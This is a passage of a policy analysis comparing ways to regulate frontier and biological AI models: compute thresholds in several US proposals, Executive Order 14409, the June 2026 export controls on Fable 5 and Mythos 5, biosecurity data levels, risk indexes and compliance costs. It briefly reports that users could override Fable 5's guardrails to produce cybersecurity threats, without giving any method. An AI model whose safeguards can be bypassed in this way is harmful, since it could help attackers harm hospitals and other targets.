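| | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
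|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Developer above it with little revenue or spending | Publishes basic facts and reports incidents | Files transparency and incident reports | No duties |
| Heavier duties start at | $500 million in revenue | $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | $500 million in AI revenue, or $1 billion a year in AI research spending |

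The proposal with the lowest compute threshold therefore requires the least from small developers. The medical start-up from the California example, with $50 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would have to file reports under the other two proposals but would be exempt under Anthropic's. However, if that model turned out to be dangerous, nobody would have to tell the government under Anthropic's proposal.

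### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked the draft the day after Politico's report. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that the draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. On 30 November he argued that 10²⁵ FLOP is about a hundredth of the compute of the leading models, which he put at roughly 10²⁷, and that richer companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller rivals (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)).

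Renting the chips for 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million at 2024 prices, which plenty of young companies can raise, so he would be right about start-ups if compute were the only test. But the framework also has tests for AI revenue and research spending, and these exempt nearly all of those companies. The medical start-up would have to earn ten times as much from AI, or spend about seven times as much on AI research as it spent on its training run, before the framework applied to it.

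Sacks did write "eventually", however, and his argument is stronger for later years. If chips keep improving at the rate assumed earlier, 10²⁵ FLOP will cost about $700,000 by 2031, and the compute test will exclude hardly any company with $500 million in AI revenue. More companies will also reach that revenue as ordinary software firms add AI features to their products. A maker of accounting software could then have to hire an evaluator to confirm that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon. That would be a false positive, but it would affect an established business, whereas Sacks described damage to start-ups.

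The framework also doesn't define what it means to "develop" a model above the threshold. It is unclear whether a company with $500 million in AI revenue would count as a developer if it adapted an open model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using a tiny fraction of that compute. Anthropic's text has no equivalent of the European Commission's one-third rule for such cases.

A yearly review could correct both problems if the agency had the power to change the criteria. But Bullock found rulemaking "almost nonexistent" in the draft bill, so Congress might have to make any correction itself.

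Exempt companies may also bear some of the burden indirectly, through their contracts. Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute the claim that revenue tests free them from compliance costs. Baker Botts advises businesses to discuss testing and incident reporting with their AI suppliers because these proposals will probably shape future contracts. A hospital might then ask a small supplier for assurances that the law requires only from OpenAI.

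In September Sacks had defined the frontier much more narrowly. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces a post in which he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they had a "duopoly" on frontier AI and should stop asking for evaluators to police the competitors behind them. By that standard, Anthropic's tests today wrongly include Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta, all of which could easily pay an evaluator. These are probably not false positives anyway, because a model a year behind the best one can still help somebody carry out a cyberattack. Sacks would leave that danger largely to product liability, which places no burden on harmless models but compensates victims only after the damage is done.

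### Claude models below 10²⁶

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the 2020 paper behind the 6ND estimate, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic had raised the possibility of such a problem in 2025, when it endorsed SB 53 and listed the 10²⁶ threshold among the parts of the law that legislators should build on.

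If the leading models use 10²⁷ FLOP, as Sacks says, then a threshold of 10²⁶, a tenth of that, is too low. It catches models that have fallen behind, which on his view are false positives. McCandlish's figure implies that the same threshold is too high, because it misses most of the recent models from one of the two companies that Sacks places at the frontier. Any dangerous models among those are false negatives.

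Both figures could be correct, because Sacks was talking about leading models in general and McCandlish about most models from one company. That company may get more out of each operation than its rivals do. If so, no single threshold would work well, since one low enough to include the Claude models would also include weaker models from developers who use compute less efficiently. California's Department of Technology, which must soon recommend whether to change the state's threshold, faces the same problem.

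McCandlish's statement warrants some caution. Anthropic was lobbying for 10²⁵ at the time, and his figure supports its case. He gave no totals for individual models and did not explain how he counted. If he included only pre-training, some of the models might exceed 10²⁶ under SB 53, which also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. "Most" is also imprecise, because Anthropic sells small, cheap models alongside its best ones. If the small models are the ones below the threshold, the state laws miss little.

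Legislators would learn far more from the compute totals for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two models the government restricted in June. If either used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a model that federal officials considered a security risk would not have met the definition of a frontier model in California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic would probably still have had to publish a safety framework in those states, since one larger model is enough to make it a frontier developer. But it would not have had to publish a report on that model or, in California, to report an incident involving it.

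A threshold of 10²⁷ would be stranger still. It would match Sacks's idea of the frontier, and it might exempt Anthropic altogether.

### Executive Order 14409

A capability trigger avoids this argument over numbers because it applies when tests show that a model can do a specified dangerous thing, regardless of its training compute. The White House adopted one on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, classified tests of a model's cyber abilities determine whether it is a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access before release, for a review of up to 30 days. According to Mondaq, the order explicitly does not require a licence or permit.

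The order would place little or no burden on most scientific models. Its tests concern cyberattacks, and a weather or protein model can't break into a computer network, so it would not be selected even if its developer had used 10²⁷ FLOP. The order would exclude Evo 2 and ESM3 for the same reason. It would also exclude a model that could design a dangerous virus but not carry out a cyberattack.

The developer of a general-purpose model has less certainty, because it can't check the model against a classified standard even after training. When Mondaq described the order, the government had not published the review's procedures or definitions either. A company planning a release would have had to guess whether officials would want to see the model and whether to allow a month for the review.

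### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June. Mondaq describes it as essentially Anthropic's more restricted Mythos model with added safety guardrails. Before the release, Anthropic showed the model to the government and worked with officials on its risks, as the new order invited companies to do.

Days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited reports that users could override Fable's guardrails and use the model to create cybersecurity threats. Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

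On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a limited group of vetted users. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The government had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) described that month's measures as an "unprecedented expansion of federal oversight".

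Anthropic worked with officials to get the controls lifted instead of going to court, and wrote that governments should block models only through a fair and transparent evaluation process. It also changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality.

In the best-documented case of harm to a user, Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government, alleging that losing the models had significantly affected its work. No comparable case of a delayed medical or scientific project has emerged. Scientists could still use Anthropic's older models or those of its competitors, and researchers who lost a few days would have had little reason to publicise the delay. But the order was poorly suited to research. Even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, a foreign postdoctoral researcher at an American university would have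 lost access while American colleagues kept it.

### Whether Fable 5 was a false positive

Fable 5 was a false positive if it did not pose the cyber risk that worried Commerce. The underlying model almost certainly had the dangerous ability. Mythos had reportedly found flaws in widely used software that human researchers had missed for decades. Defenders want that ability to repair flaws and attackers want it to exploit them, which makes the model dual-use. It is unclear how easily an ordinary user could have bypassed the guardrails.

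Even though the controls were lifted, outsiders can't tell whether the order was justified without seeing the evidence behind it. If Anthropic fixed a serious weakness during those 18 days, Commerce was right to act and the restriction worked. If the guardrails were much the same on 30 June as on 12 June, either the danger had been small or the government lifted the controls on a model that was still dangerous.

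The remedy was too broad in either case. Commerce wanted to keep foreign nationals from using the model, but Americans lost access too. The 90-minute deadline left no time to build a nationality check or negotiate a narrower measure, such as switching off the model's answers to security questions.

If anyone could use Fable 5 to attack a hospital's computers, waiting weeks for a hearing would have been reckless. The discretion that let officials act without that wait also let them end the restriction quickly. By contrast, under the EU's AI Act, a company whose model the Commission has designated must wait six months before it can ask for reconsideration.

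Users and developers could not know beforehand what would lead to a ban or what would end one. Mondaq reports that the administration also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, again without a published standard. Representative Ted Lieu, who was proposing a law on shutting down AI systems, complained that Commerce had been forced to resort awkwardly to an export law, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). A research group that plans a year's work around one model needs to know about such risks, and a company has little reason to co-operate with a voluntary review that doesn't protect it from an overnight order.

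With a published compute threshold, Anthropic would have known that it had to test and report on its models, but not how badly a guardrail has to fail before the government may withdraw a model. Settling that requires a published standard for withdrawing models and a quick way to contest a withdrawal. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi and wants strong powers to block models, favours a formal procedure in which the government could stop a model at once and the company could quickly challenge the decision in court.

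Anthropic's draft bill would set such a standard, and it would be demanding. Had it been law, Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that Fable 5 posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and reports of faulty guardrails might well have fallen short. Yet the bill might not prevent a repeat of June. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, confirmed that the new power would not replace the government's export controls, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Commerce could therefore still send another letter with a 90-minute deadline instead of going to court under the new law.

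## Screening biological models by data and tested capability

Executive Order 14110 treated a model of plant enzymes and a model of influenza proteins alike if their developers used the same amount of compute. To tell such models apart, some biosecurity researchers have since proposed testing what a model can do or rating how easily people could misuse it, and others have proposed controlling the most sensitive training data. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

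### Testing for dangerous abilities

Biological design tools are AI models that predict or design molecules such as proteins. In September 2025 the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, an American non-profit, published a white paper on them, *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*. In it, Rivera (2025) calls compute thresholds "a poor proxy for risk" and advises policymakers to move away from them.

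Rivera's main evidence is a comparison of two protein models. AlphaFold 3 took 1.38 × 10²³ FLOP to train, slightly more than the order's threshold for biological models. RFdiffusion took 2.14 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 470 times less than the threshold. Yet RFdiffusion can design proteins that don't exist in nature, and Rivera thinks this ability could create more hazards than predicting protein structures.

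Rivera describes the lower threshold as covering models trained mainly on biological data, but the order limits it to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. AlphaFold 3 was also trained on three-dimensional structures, so its developer could have argued that the lower threshold didn't apply. If it didn't, the order would have covered neither model.

Compute also predicts performance poorly on some narrow tasks. ProteinGym, a public set of benchmarks, includes tests of how well models predict the effects of mutations on proteins. GEMME, a model with only a handful of parameters, ranks tenth among the 72 models with reported results, ahead of some much larger protein language models.

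Rivera would use capability thresholds instead. Officials would work out how someone could cause harm with a design tool, list the abilities this would take, decide what level of each should trigger a review, and develop tests for it. Two candidate abilities come from the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025): inferring from a pathogen's genetic sequence how readily it spreads or causes disease, and designing new viruses that can reproduce.

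The Department of Commerce could require private developers of models that might have such abilities to file reports and submit to testing before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would run the tests. The White House science office would require two reviews of federally funded research, one before the grant and one before release. Rivera wants the office to write a narrow definition of computer-based pathogen research first, so that most biologists never face a review.

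No agency has set these thresholds, so it is unclear which of today's models they would catch. They would probably not catch Evo 2 as released, because it performs poorly on human viruses. They might also miss RFdiffusion, because neither of the two candidate abilities covers protein design. To catch RFdiffusion, which Rivera cites in arguing against compute thresholds, officials would need to add an ability such as designing toxic proteins.

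Testing is the hardest part of screening. The usual measures compare a model's predictions with laboratory results, which shows its accuracy but little about the harm it could do. Rivera wants experiments like those used for chatbots, which measure how much a model helps people progress on a dangerous task. Testers could also ask a model to design harmless stand-ins for dangerous molecules, but a model that does well on the stand-ins might do badly on the dangerous ones, making it a false positive. Design tools also differ so much that one test would not suit them all.

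Someone also has to choose which models to test. Before awarding a grant, reviewers would have to predict what a model will be able to do, the same problem that led regulators to use compute thresholds.

### A short list for federal testing

In a commentary for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Hopkins predicts that only a "very small" number of biological models merit the same federal evaluation as frontier systems, and suggests how CAISI could choose them. CAISI would consider a model's training data, parameters and compute, how general it is, how well it works with other models, and how far it can act on its own. Compute would still help to identify models worth testing, but a large plant-enzyme model would not qualify on compute alone.

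CAISI would offer to evaluate the chosen developers' models under voluntary agreements. A false positive would do very little harm, because a developer that thought CAISI had picked a harmless model could decline, but the developer of a dangerous model could decline too.

Hopkins wants the tests to focus on abilities that could contribute to a pandemic. She argues that running dozens of expensive tests for every possible biological harm would be hard to sustain and could shift attention to smaller risks.

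### The RAND Europe index

In 2025, RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to find the most worrying AI-enabled biological tools by surveying the whole field. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes their method.

The researchers divided the tools into eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. A literature search found 890 tools, experts suggested another 196, and a targeted search added 45, for a total of 1,131. The researchers judged that 367 of these might have frontier capabilities. They chose 57 of those, covering a range of tasks, designs and potential misuses, and rated each on its misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability.

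| Rating | Number of tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red, action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber, consider action case by case | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

The 13 Red tools are only about 1% of the 1,131, so the 23% is not a share of all biological tools. Not all of the others got a full assessment, so the true number of worrying tools could be higher. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 61.5% of the high-risk group were fully open source, which is eight of the 13.

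Narrowing the field before testing also keeps down the number of false positives. Suppose that exactly 13 tools are dangerous, and that a test catches all of them but wrongly flags 5% of harmless tools. The number of false positives depends on how many tools take the test:

all 1,131 tools: 0.05 × (1,131 − 13) ≈ 56

the 57 finalists: 0.05 × (57 − 13) ≈ 2

With the same test, regulators would investigate 56 harmless tools in the first case and two in the second. The shorter list helps only if it includes the dangerous tools, and the people who draw it up must rely on their own judgement.

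The index has no legal force, so a Red rating imposes no duty on anyone. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a hackathon paper by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), reports that the index does not name the tools it rated, so outsiders cannot check how it treated ESM3, Evo 2 or RFdiffusion. Manlangit and colleagues think the index's creators withheld the names to avoid helping people misuse the tools. Secrecy may be sensible, but it prevents a developer from contesting a mistaken rating and a hospital from finding out that it relies on a Red tool.

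Useful tools are likely to score badly. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives examples of what Red tools can do, including predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Vaccine developers want the same predictions, so a tool like the one BioNTech and InstaDeep used on COVID variants could be rated Red. That would not be a false positive, but the rating would not measure what society would lose by restricting the tool. Zakaria lists cost-benefit analysis among the improvements needed in future assessments.

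The availability score also counts against groups that share their work, which is normal in academic biology. If two groups build equally capable tools and one publishes its parameters, the open tool should rate as riskier. This reflects a real risk, since anyone can misuse an open tool. But a developer could improve its rating by restricting access without making the tool any safer in the hands of the people who still have it.

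*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, also uses capability and accessibility but adds the potential consequences of misuse. It rates protein design as a moderate risk that becomes a leading concern when the user can also have the designs synthesised. The review describes its tiers as a rough guide for governance, not a validated score. A regulator would need a more reliable rating before using it to impose duties on a laboratory.

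RAND is building an observatory to keep the assessments up to date. The public would see summaries, while trusted governments would get the details. Developers would get a calculator that estimates a tool's risk from its characteristics and planned release. A small laboratory could use it to check its own model cheaply, although RAND says the result would not certify that the model is safe.

### Grading pathogen data

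A model's abilities depend partly on the data it learns from, so another approach is to control the few kinds of data that could make a biological model dangerous. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for such controls to a wider scientific audience in *Science*.

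| Level | Main kinds of data | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All biological data not listed below | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants | Users with managed access, whose activity the provider logs |
| BDL-2 | Data on how viruses with pandemic potential in animals spread between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Users with an accredited identity |
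| BDL-3 | Data on how human viruses spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment | Users with approval for a particular use |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants more dangerous than known natural ones | Users who pass screening beforehand |

The vast majority of biological data would stay at BDL-0, with no restrictions, so a developer could train a plant-enzyme model of any size without asking permission.

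The evidence for this approach comes mainly from models whose developers left out viral data. Evo 2 did badly on human viruses as a result. The open version of ESM3 was trained without viral proteins and others that its developers considered potentially concerning, and according to Rivera it was much worse at predicting the fitness of viruses than a version trained without this filter. Neither exclusion significantly reduced the model's general performance. The open ESM3's weaker performance on viruses weakens the argument by Qureshi and colleagues that it is the most worrying version.

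A new Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, would write the detailed rules. The scientist in charge of a project would classify the data before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would review the most worrying experiments itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would apply to companies as well as to universities with federal grants. Hopkins, by contrast, suggests making managed access to dangerous datasets a condition of federal funding or of using government-funded compute.

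The controls would apply only to new data, so the data already used to train today's models would not bring any of them under the controls. Developers could also keep using the viral sequences in public databases. The controls would cover a company that trained a protein model on its own new measurements of how mutations help a human virus spread, however little compute it used.

At BDL-3 and BDL-4, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computing system that holds the data. They would send their code to it and take away only results that had passed a check. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, to study patients' records. The environment should also block the export of a model's parameters if its training data was highly hazardous. A vaccine group using such data could train its model there but couldn't publish it for others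 to build on. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that existing environments have not had to support large AI training runs, and they want Congress to pay for one that small laboratories could use.

### Vaccine researchers and the wrong kind of delay

Data controls can restrict a harmless vaccine project because they apply before anyone knows what a model will be able to do. A group that collected BDL-3 data and trained a model on it would need approval and a secure environment, even if the model turned out to predict nothing useful to an attacker.

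At the National Institutes of Health, committees can take months to decide whether a scientist may use human genetic data, and applicants have complained of arbitrary decisions that are hard to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore include deadlines and appeals in their proposal. They would also lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, examines how the system would have worked early in the pandemic. Much would have depended on how quickly officials declared that the exemption applied. The exemption also comes too late for research done before an outbreak, because vaccine designers need to study related viruses in advance, when access to the data would still be controlled.

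The National Academies raise the more basic objection that nobody can identify in advance which data points enable only harmful predictions. Removing data that helps a model predict greater virulence could also prevent it from predicting that a viral vector vaccine, which uses a modified virus to deliver its contents, won't cause disease. Developers would usually have to exclude large amounts of data.

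This objection is stronger against leaving data out altogether than against the BDL system, which lets approved scientists train on it. But it also affects where to draw the lines between levels. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that measurements of what viruses do are especially important for dangerous abilities, and they point out that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If sequences are enough to produce those abilities, the controls at the higher levels would burden vaccine researchers and still fail to stop someone from training a dangerous model on less restricted data.

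The proposed definitions are also vague. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing American research rules for having scientists judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen, but each of their levels above BDL-0 covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system certain things. They expect the Board to replace this wording with lists of virus families, data types and quantities. Until it did, two committees could classify the same vaccine study differently.

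### Access controls and training controls

Managed access applies to everyone who wants to use a model, while controls on training apply only to the few groups that build them. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, would set access according to risk, and gives vaccine-development tools as an example of why this is necessary.

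Rivera does not think managed access suits current biological tools, because nobody has defined which abilities would justify it. An academic group would have to pay for servers, maintain the software and decide which applicants to trust, usually with no extra money or staff. Users couldn't train the model further on their own data, which requires its parameters, or easily connect it to other tools.

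AlphaFold 3 shows how restrictions can frustrate researchers. Its developer first limited users to ten submissions a day and withheld the code even from peer reviewers. Scientists complained in an open letter that reviewers couldn't properly assess the model and that other groups might waste time recreating it. Researchers had already built OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold 2.

The burden also grows with the number of users. Arc Institute has counted more than 100,000 downloads of Evo 2. If a tenth of those came from separate users and each spent an hour proving their identity, the total would be 10,000 hours, twice what the Commerce Department expected all respondents combined to spend each year on its proposed reporting rule. Evo 2 may never need identity checks, but the estimate suggests why managed access makes sense for only a few models.

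A "passport" could reduce the work by letting researchers apply for access only once. Rivera praises the example of All of Us, an American health research programme that shares genetic and medical data. An institution takes responsibility for its researchers, who must complete training, pass an exam, agree to a code of conduct and describe each new project. Rivera suggests that if future models justify restrictions, the Department of Energy's national laboratories could host them on the same principle, so that universities wouldn't have to.

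Access controls let an approved vaccine researcher use a model that knows about human viruses, whereas leaving that knowledge out of the model makes it equally unhelpful to everyone. Exclusion can also be partly undone, as researchers have shown by restoring some of the abilities that developers had tried to keep out of a published model. But access controls work only while the developer keeps the model's parameters private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

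Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that controlling data could make it safer to publish models. If the data needed to make an open model dangerous is hard to get, the model's developer has less reason to restrict it. A small number of pathogen researchers would bear more of the burden so that most biologists could keep their tools open.

Of three hypothetical models, one is trained on public data on plant enzymes. A vaccine company trains the other two on its own new BDL-3 data, and both can predict how a human virus might become more dangerous.

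| Rule | Plant-enzyme model, 10²⁴ FLOP | Vaccine model, 3 × 10²³ FLOP | Smaller vaccine model, 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold of 10²³ | Developer reports | Developer reports | No duty |
| Capability trigger | No duty if officials can rule out testing | Review before release | Review before release |
| Biosecurity Data Levels | No restriction | Approval and secure training | Approval and secure training |
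| Managed access tiered by risk | Open to all | Approved users only | Approved users only |

The three alternatives to compute classify these models better than the threshold does, because they exempt the plant-enzyme model and cover the smaller vaccine model. But they also burden the vaccine company more than the order's reporting duty did. A data control could delay its training, and an access control could limit who benefits from the result.

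Those limits would affect some vaccine researchers more than others. Rivera expects restrictions on data to favour well-funded or established groups, which can produce their own data or obtain privileged access. A small laboratory in a country without an accreditation system might have no one to vouch for it, even if it was working on a virus spreading nearby.

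## What crossing a threshold costs

The total cost of a compute threshold depends on how many models cross it and how much each crossing costs the developer and anyone waiting to use the model. Forecasters have made a fair attempt at counting the models, but estimates of the costs are scarce, and some come from organisations with a position on the rules.

### How many models cross

In April 2025 Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning published *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast through 2028. They expected the total compute available for AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training models for release, falling to 30% from 2027, and the rest to running models and experiments. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went into models within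 a factor of ten of the largest.

Several of these inputs are guesses. The growth rate is a weighted average of another forecaster's 3.4-fold estimate and the 6.3-fold growth of earlier years, with weights that Kumar and Manning call subjective. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying inputs. The table gives the median number of models and, in brackets, the range that contains 90% of the results.

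| By the end of | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning checked their method by using it to reproduce the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every real count fell within the range it gave. This is a weak test because they had fitted the method to data from the same years.

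Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives a partial check on the later figures. It has 33 entries, the newest from mid-2025, and the forecast's median for that point is about 34, halfway between 23 and 45. The count is too uncertain to confirm such a close match, because Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and could not rule out that another 22 models belong on the list. The list is also too old to test the forecast of 77 models for the end of 2026.

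Epoch AI also searched for biological models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and found none. The growth in these counts therefore comes from general-purpose models and video generators, not from the protein and DNA models that scientists train for themselves.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches a similar total by projecting investment in the largest training run. It projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24. The figure is about 10 in its pessimistic scenario for AI investment and about 80 in its optimistic one. By 2030, the middle projection is 235 models, with 61 in the pessimistic scenario and 528 in the optimistic one. Both forecasts use the same database, so errors in it could affect both.

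That database covers only notable models, such as those that are widely cited, widely used or expensive to train. Nearly every model close to the frontier qualifies, but many smaller ones don't. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10²³ FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable. Forecasts like these will therefore probably fall well short of the number of developers that the lower European threshold affects.

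The counts also differ from the number of models a particular law covers. Kumar and Manning include Chinese models that may never be offered in Europe, but leave out models that other companies have modified, even though modifying a model could bring a company under the AI Act.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

A fixed threshold covers more models every year because the largest training runs keep growing. Suppose it starts at about a third of the compute of the largest model. By Kumar and Manning's medians, developers release six to eight models a year above that level. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold over the next year, the rate in Epoch AI's middle scenario, the threshold is then only about a fifteenth of the largest run's compute. The medians now imply between 15 and 24 new models above the threshold, and the previous year's models are still above it.

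A relative threshold moves with the largest model. If regulators set it at a tenth of the largest run to date, Kumar and Manning expect it to cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend and a 90% range of roughly 6 to 35. The median estimates fall within the range of 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues want the European Union to concentrate on. A regulator could also fix the number of models directly, as Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* does by defining a frontier model as one of the ten largest by training compute at the time of its release.

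A steady count of models above the threshold makes it much easier to hire the right number of evaluators, but it doesn't measure danger. Kumar and Manning point out that the choice between an absolute and a relative threshold depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being ahead of other models. Suppose models become able to help with a biological attack at 10²⁶ FLOP. Once the largest run reaches 10²⁸, a relative threshold set at a tenth of it would be 10²⁷, and a developer could train a model with that ability without telling anyone. Unless society had learned to defend itself by then, the relative threshold would keep the regulator's workload steady but miss dangerous models.

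### What compliance costs

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) gives the most specific estimate for Europe. It puts the cost of compliance at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model, for models trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. For a €50 million investment, that is €35,000 to €670,000.

The Future Society, a think tank, based its estimate on the strictest set of duties then under discussion and calls its assumptions very conservative. But it was urging negotiators to adopt stricter rules, and a low estimate helped its case. It published the analysis in December 2023, before the AI Act was final, so its percentages aren't based on the duties now in force.

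The EU has since published a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the code gives no cost and says only that assessing and reducing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". The article also reports a cost estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office for "high-risk" systems: about $600,000 at first and $100,000 a year after that. These systems are a separate category in the Act that depends on how people use the AI, so the estimate doesn't apply to crossing 10²⁵ FLOP.

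Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, judged in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that big companies could mostly meet the most intensive requirements of that earlier draft. His judgment applies to companies like Google, but it doesn't show what a small developer would pay to comply.

The main official figure in the United States is still the Commerce Department's estimate of 5,000 hours a year for its proposed reporting rule, and it came from the agency that wanted the information. No one appears to have published an estimate of what California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 will cost developers. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers costs to the state. In its estimates, the group planning the public computing cluster will claim thousands or low tens of thousands of dollars in expenses, and the cost of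 enforcing the whistleblower rules is unknown but potentially significant.

AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* warns that AI legislation could cost billions of dollars across the economy, but also calls estimates of compliance costs "notoriously unreliable". Its author asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours that two rules would require, one of them from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. This gives a rough idea with little effort, but the chatbots had no record of the hours companies actually spent complying with a new rule. Their makers are also among the companies that AI reporting rules are meant to cover.

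Small differences in wording can change the cost a good deal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, starting when they have a "reasonable belief" that one has happened. To meet that deadline, a company may need someone on call over a holiday weekend who can decide whether a strange log entry justifies a report. Staff who work office hours can meet California's deadline. New York's regulators can also write more rules, so the cost may change after the law takes effect.

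All these estimates concern what developers spend. A threshold can also impose costs that never appear in a compliance budget.

| Cost | Typical cause | Where someone could find a record | What is public for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Notices, safety frameworks, incident reports | Staff timesheets | Commerce's estimate of 5,000 hours a year |
| Testing | Evaluations, red-teaming, outside audits | Invoices and chip use | No separate estimate |
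| Delay | Permits, reviews before release, suspensions | Planned and actual release dates | Single cases, such as the 18 days of controls on Fable 5 |
| Projects never started | Fear of the other three | No register | Nothing |

Developers pay for the paperwork and testing and can report how much they spent. Delay also harms patients, doctors and other scientists, who may not know that a rule caused it. When a laboratory decides not to train a model, no application or invoice records the loss, and the people who would have used the model don't know they missed it.

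If developers shrink their models to avoid a regulatory duty, an unusual number of models should appear just below the threshold. This pattern is hard to detect because many developers don't publish their training compute, and Epoch AI's estimates are often too rough to tell a model at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP from one at 1.1 × 10²⁵. Even good data wouldn't show the projects that developers dropped altogether.

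### A decision rule

A regulator can weigh these costs against the harm that scrutiny prevents. It should flag a model if

p × L > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the model is hazardous, L is the expected harm that scrutiny would avert if it is, and C is the cost of scrutinising the model if it is harmless. The left side is the expected gain from catching a dangerous model, and the right side is the expected loss from a false positive. Rearranging gives the lowest probability at which scrutiny is worthwhile:

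p > C / (L + C)

L and C both depend on the duty, so the same model can justify one duty and not another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 3% chance of being hazardous and that a hazardous model would do $100 million of harm on average. A notification would cost $20,000 to file and let officials prevent 1% of that harm. A six-month delay would prevent half the harm, but if the model is harmless, it would cost $10 million in idle staff and lost benefits.

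| | Notification | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Harm averted if hazardous (L) | $1 million | $50 million |
| Cost if harmless (C) | $20,000 | $10 million |
| p × L | $30,000 | $1.5 million |
| (1 − p) × C | $19,400 | $9.7 million |
| Worth imposing at p = 3%? | Yes | No |
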